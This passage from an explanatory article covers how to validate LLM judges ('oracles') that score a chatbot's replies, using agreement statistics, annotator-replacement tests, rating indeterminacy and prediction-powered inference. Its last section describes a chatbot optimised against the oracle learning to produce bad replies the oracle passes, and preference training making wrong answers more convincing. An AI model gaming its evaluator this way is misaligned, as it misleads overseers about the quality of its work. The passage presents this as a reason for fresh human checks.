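HCA = Σ *w*(*R* − *D*) / Σ *w*(*R* − *C*).

The random scores follow the raters' overall habits. The invented example below assumes that all five scores are equally common.

| Raters' scores | Oracle's score | *C* | *D* | *R* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.60 | 0.93 |
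| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.73 | 0 |

The HCA is 0.62. The third reply doesn't count, because its raters are further from each other than from a random score.

A score above 1 on this measure means only that the judge was closer to the raters than they were to each other, which a judge can achieve by choosing safe middle ratings. GPT-4 scored 0.87 for "why", and an older open model, QwQ-32B, scored 0.91. On readability, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.99 by itself, while CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, which combine judgements, scored 1.13 and 1.09. The margins of error overlap, so it is unclear whether combining judgements helped.

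Low-consensus messages make up half of the "why" data but only 17% of the weight in HCA, so the score reflects little of how an oracle performs on contested items. This makes sense for ranking oracles on questions with a clear answer, but a company that wants to know how its oracle treats divisive apologies has to look at those replies separately. The researchers recommend keeping human review for contested items.

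### Can the oracle take a rater's place?

Scores and baselines still leave the company to decide how small a gap is small enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three raters and typically 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how well the oracle's label agrees with the remaining raters' labels, and how well the left-out rater's label does.
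2. Calculate the share of items on which the oracle did at least as well as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the oracle. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the oracle's share is significantly larger than the rater's share minus a margin, *ε*. If so, the oracle "wins" against this rater.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
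5. Accept the oracle if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The margin is larger when human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice of margin can decide the result. Suppose that, over 100 replies, the oracle agrees better with the other raters on 12, the left-out rater does on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the oracle's share is 82% and the rater's is 88%. The oracle wins with a margin of 0.2, because its share is significantly above 68%, but not with a margin of 0.1, because its share isn't significantly above 78%. An oracle can therefore fall further short of an expert than of a crowd worker and still replace them. This makes sense financially because experts' labels cost more, but it doesn't mean that the oracle is as good as the expert.

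Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten collections of labels. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. The models are now old, but the differences between tasks are still useful. When judging photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour features but did poorly on shape. When judging replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support, every model passed on sensitivity, but on four of the other nine qualities, none did. A company should therefore test its oracle separately on tone, accuracy and refund rules.

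The test assumes that an oracle should reproduce what raters have in common. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for pass or fail labels, an oracle that always gives the majority's verdict gets the best possible result. An oracle can therefore pass while ignoring a consistent minority, just as majority labels do. If poor raters label inconsistently, passing is usually harder because there is little agreement for the oracle to match. But someone who wants the oracle to pass could deliberately choose weak raters for the comparison, so the company should report how well its raters agreed.

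#### When raters label different replies

The alternative annotator test needs raters who have labelled the same items, which is rare in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* drops this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the oracle's label and measures how much agreement among the three labels changes. It repeats this with many random samples of items and labels. By default, the oracle passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

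The researchers tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) with one standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each case. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 collections. Every model passed at identifying opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging persuasion or loneliness. Rater disagreement cannot explain the failures on loneliness, because the raters agreed almost perfectly on it, with an alpha of 0.90.

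One collection had known correct answers, which allowed a check of the test. The model was at least as accurate as the average rater in nine combinations of model and prompt, and eight of these passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The permitted loss grows with the raters' disagreement, so a bad oracle can pass if the raters barely agree. In simulations, random labels began to pass once the raters' alpha fell below 0.1, so the researchers advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Many datasets of preferences between generated outputs have a lower alpha. If the company wants the oracle to represent several groups of customers, it can run the test separately for each group, but it needs at least three labels per reply from every group.

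### Which people should the oracle agree with?

All these checks treat the panel of raters as fixed, but another panel may produce a very different result. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowd workers each scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The judge was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model. The table shows correlations averaged over the four qualities.

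| | With the experts' average score | With the crowd's average score |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Held-out rater from the same panel | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| The experts' average score | – | 0.04 |

The same judge looks fairly good when checked against the experts but useless when checked against the crowd. A larger model would probably not agree better with the crowd, because that agreement hardly changed as the judge grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did.

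One worker's scores predicted the average of the others' well, so the crowd's scores were not random. But they depended on which article was summarized, not on which of 16 systems wrote the summary. In the experts' scores, the system explained 18% to 34% of the variation. A company comparing chatbots would therefore learn almost nothing from this crowd.

The study shows that a high held-out human baseline is only a sign of consistency. It doesn't show that the experts were right, and they probably agreed more because they saw each other's first-round scores before scoring the summaries again. Before using a panel to check the oracle, the company can test whether the panel's labels separate replies that ought to differ, such as those from a good chatbot and a deliberately poor one.

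### When a rater would accept either label

So far, disagreement has meant that different raters choose different labels. A single rater may also find both "pass" and "fail" defensible for a slightly stiff apology, but the form allows only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this forced choice can lead a company to pick the wrong oracle.

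Suppose the raters find both "pass" and "fail" defensible for 40 out of 100 replies, and always choose "pass" when forced to pick one. Oracle A identifies the same defensible labels as the raters for every reply, but outputs "fail" when both are defensible, so it matches the raters on only 60 replies. Oracle B outputs "pass" in those cases, as the raters do, but also passes 20 insulting replies that every rater considers unacceptable, so it matches them on 80. A company that picks the oracle with the higher agreement will choose oracle B, although all of its mismatches are real mistakes and none of oracle A's are.

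Guerdan and colleagues describe the labels a company receives as the result of three steps. A rater first has a set of labels they would accept after careful thought. Slips may change this set. The rater then picks one label from it. In their notation,

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*),

where *θ* is the share of raters with each set of acceptable labels, *E* contains the probabilities of slips, *F* contains the probabilities of choosing each label from a set, and *O* is the share of raters who give each label.

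The company sees only *O* and generally cannot infer *θ* from it, even if nobody makes a mistake. If half the raters pass a reply and half fail it, the two halves may firmly disagree, or all the raters may accept both labels and have picked one at random. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not show which is the case.

The solution is to let raters tick every label they consider reasonable, or to add a third option to the form for replies where both labels are defensible. The company can then calculate the share of raters who would accept each label and compare this with the oracle's answers to the same question, for example by averaging the squared differences. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one label per item with the third option was as useful for choosing a judge as three labels without it. Raters' slips usually mattered less than forced choices, because slips affect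 all the judges' scores in a similar way.

#### The test on toxic comments

The researchers then compared five language models as judges of toxic online comments. The existing labels were forced choices that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category. The researchers therefore had to assume how many raters in that category would also have accepted "toxic", and they tried several values. For each value, they selected a judge by different measures and checked how often each selected judge matched the raters' decisions to allow or block a comment.

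| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge selected by agreement with the majority label | 61% | 66% | 68% | 55% | 42% |
| Judge selected by squared error on acceptable labels | 6% | 26% | 52% | 79% | 96% |
| Best of the five judges | 61% | 66% | 68% | 84% | 100% |

If the share is 30%, the usual method selects a judge that makes the right decision 55% of the time, while the best judge does so 84% of the time. The paper's headline result, that the selected judge performs 34% worse than the best one, comes from this case. But at shares up to 20%, the usual method selects the best judge, and the squared error on acceptable labels selects a much worse one. The experiment shows that the choice of measure can matter a great deal, but not that one measure is always better. Which measure does better depends on the share, which was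 an assumption in the experiment. A company could ask its raters instead.

The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports improvements of up to 31% in the selected judge. Its experiments covered nine commercial models and eleven rating tasks, according to a summary on daily.dev, and asking raters for every acceptable label again gave better results.

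### Correcting the pass rate

A company often uses its oracle to estimate what share of the chatbot's replies is acceptable. Even an oracle with known weaknesses can be useful for this, because the company can correct for them. Suppose the oracle passes 95% of good replies and fails 60% of bad ones, so it wrongly passes the other 40%. If a share *π* of all replies is good, the oracle's pass rate is

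*q* = 0.95*π* + 0.40(1 − *π*).

If the oracle passes 80% of replies, solving for *π* gives

*π* = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.73.

So about 73% of the replies are good, not 80%. The correction fails if the oracle passes good and bad replies equally often, because the denominator is then zero and its verdicts contain no information about which replies are good. The closer the two pass rates are, the more a small error in either changes the result.

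The two rates come from human labels and are themselves uncertain. Suppose raters label 200 random replies, with these results:

| | Oracle: pass | Oracle: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: good | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| Raters: bad | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 157 | 43 | 200 |

These labels give the rates of 95% and 60%, but the corrected pass rate of 73% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, mostly because only 60 replies were bad. If the company counted the raters' passes directly, it would get 70% with a margin of about six points. The correction is therefore a poor use of labels that come from the replies the company wants to assess. It is more useful when the company has no labels for a new batch but knows the oracle's error rates from an earlier one, provided those rates have not changed.

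### Prediction-powered inference

There is a better way to combine a small human sample with many automatic verdicts. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the oracle's pass rate on all replies and adjusts it by the average difference between raters and oracle on the labelled sample:

estimate = oracle's pass rate on all replies + (raters' pass rate − oracle's pass rate) on the sample.

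Suppose the oracle passes 80% of 10,000 replies. On the 200 labelled replies, the raters pass 70% and the oracle passes 78.5%, which is 8.5 points higher. Subtracting 8.5 points from 80% gives an estimate that raters would pass 71.5% of all the replies. The margin of error is about 5.4 points, compared with 6.4 using the human labels alone. To get the same precision without the oracle, the company would need about 280 labels instead of 200.

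The method works because the oracle's pass rates indicate whether the sample was typical. The oracle passed a slightly smaller share of the 200 replies than of all 10,000, so the sample was probably a little worse than average, and the estimate moves up from 70%. The sample has to be random, because if the company had labelled only replies the oracle was uncertain about, the difference of 8.5 points would not apply to the rest.

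The better the oracle, the smaller the differences and the more precise the estimate. A poor oracle doesn't bias the estimate in a large random sample, but a bad enough one can make the margin of error wider than it would be with human labels alone. Later versions of the method give the oracle less weight when its verdicts are weak predictors of the raters' verdicts.

Both methods correct the oracle towards the raters' labels, so they cannot correct the raters' mistakes. When raters disagree, the meaning of the estimate also depends on how the replies are labelled. If one randomly chosen rater labels each sampled reply, prediction-powered inference estimates the average share of raters who would pass a reply. With majority labels, it estimates the share of replies that most raters would pass. If 60% of raters would pass any given reply, the first figure is 60% and the second is close to 100%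 for a large panel. The company should decide which quantity it wants before it collects the labels. Forced choices also distort both the human labels and any estimate built on them, according to Guerdan and colleagues.

### Checking again after a change

An oracle's error rates apply only to the mix of outputs they were measured on. Suppose an oracle fails 90% of rude replies, 30% of replies with a wrong delivery date, and 5% of good replies. If bad replies are split equally between the two kinds, it fails 60% of them overall. The company then updates its chatbot so that it is never rude, but 15% of its replies still give a wrong date. The oracle now passes 91% of all replies. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate that 93% are good, when the true figure is 85%. The estimate is too high, even though the oracle and the raters' standards haven't changed, because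 the bad replies that remain are the kind the oracle usually misses.

If the oracle is a commercial language model, the provider may update it without notice. To rule this out, *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* records which versions its model names referred to during the experiments. The company can also record the version it uses, and rerun the oracle on a fixed set of old replies from time to time. If the verdicts change, the company has to measure the oracle's error rates again.

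A larger problem arises when the company uses the oracle to improve the chatbot. The simplest way is to have the chatbot rewrite each reply until the oracle passes it. In the earlier example, 73% of replies were good, and the oracle passed 95% of those and 40% of the bad ones. If rewrites are as good as first attempts on average, about 86% of the replies that customers receive will be good. This is an improvement, but the oracle's pass rate is now 100%. Correcting that figure with the old error rates would give 109%, which is impossible, so those rates no longer apply. Rewriting has removed every reply that the oracle would fail, so the oracle passes all the bad replies that remain.

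Training the chatbot on the oracle's verdicts may teach it to produce the kinds of bad reply that the oracle passes. The oracle's own scores can also keep rising without any real improvement, as they did in Wu's experiment with swapped labels.

Even training that doesn't target a particular oracle can make errors harder to find. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's explanations help others see that its answer is wrong. They used three language models as raters to judge answers to school mathematics problems. Without an explanation, the raters misjudged some wrong answers as correct. When they also read the explanation by a model called Tulu 3.1, they recognized 72% of these answers as wrong. That figure fell to 60% after the developers trained Tulu further on preferences between answers. The researchers suspect that this training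 made explanations of wrong answers more fluent and convincing.

The training did not use these raters' verdicts, so the study does not directly test optimising against an oracle. The raters were also models, although they agreed moderately with 19 students in a smaller test (kappa of about 0.5). The result is still a reason to recheck an oracle after any training that rewards replies people like, because the oracle's share of false passes may rise while the chatbot's replies seem to improve.

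After each major change, the company should have raters label a new random sample of the chatbot's replies without seeing the oracle's verdicts. The sample has to include replies that the oracle passed, or the check will miss false passes. The company has to keep these labels out of the training data until the check is finished. If it trains on them afterwards, it will need new ones for the next check.
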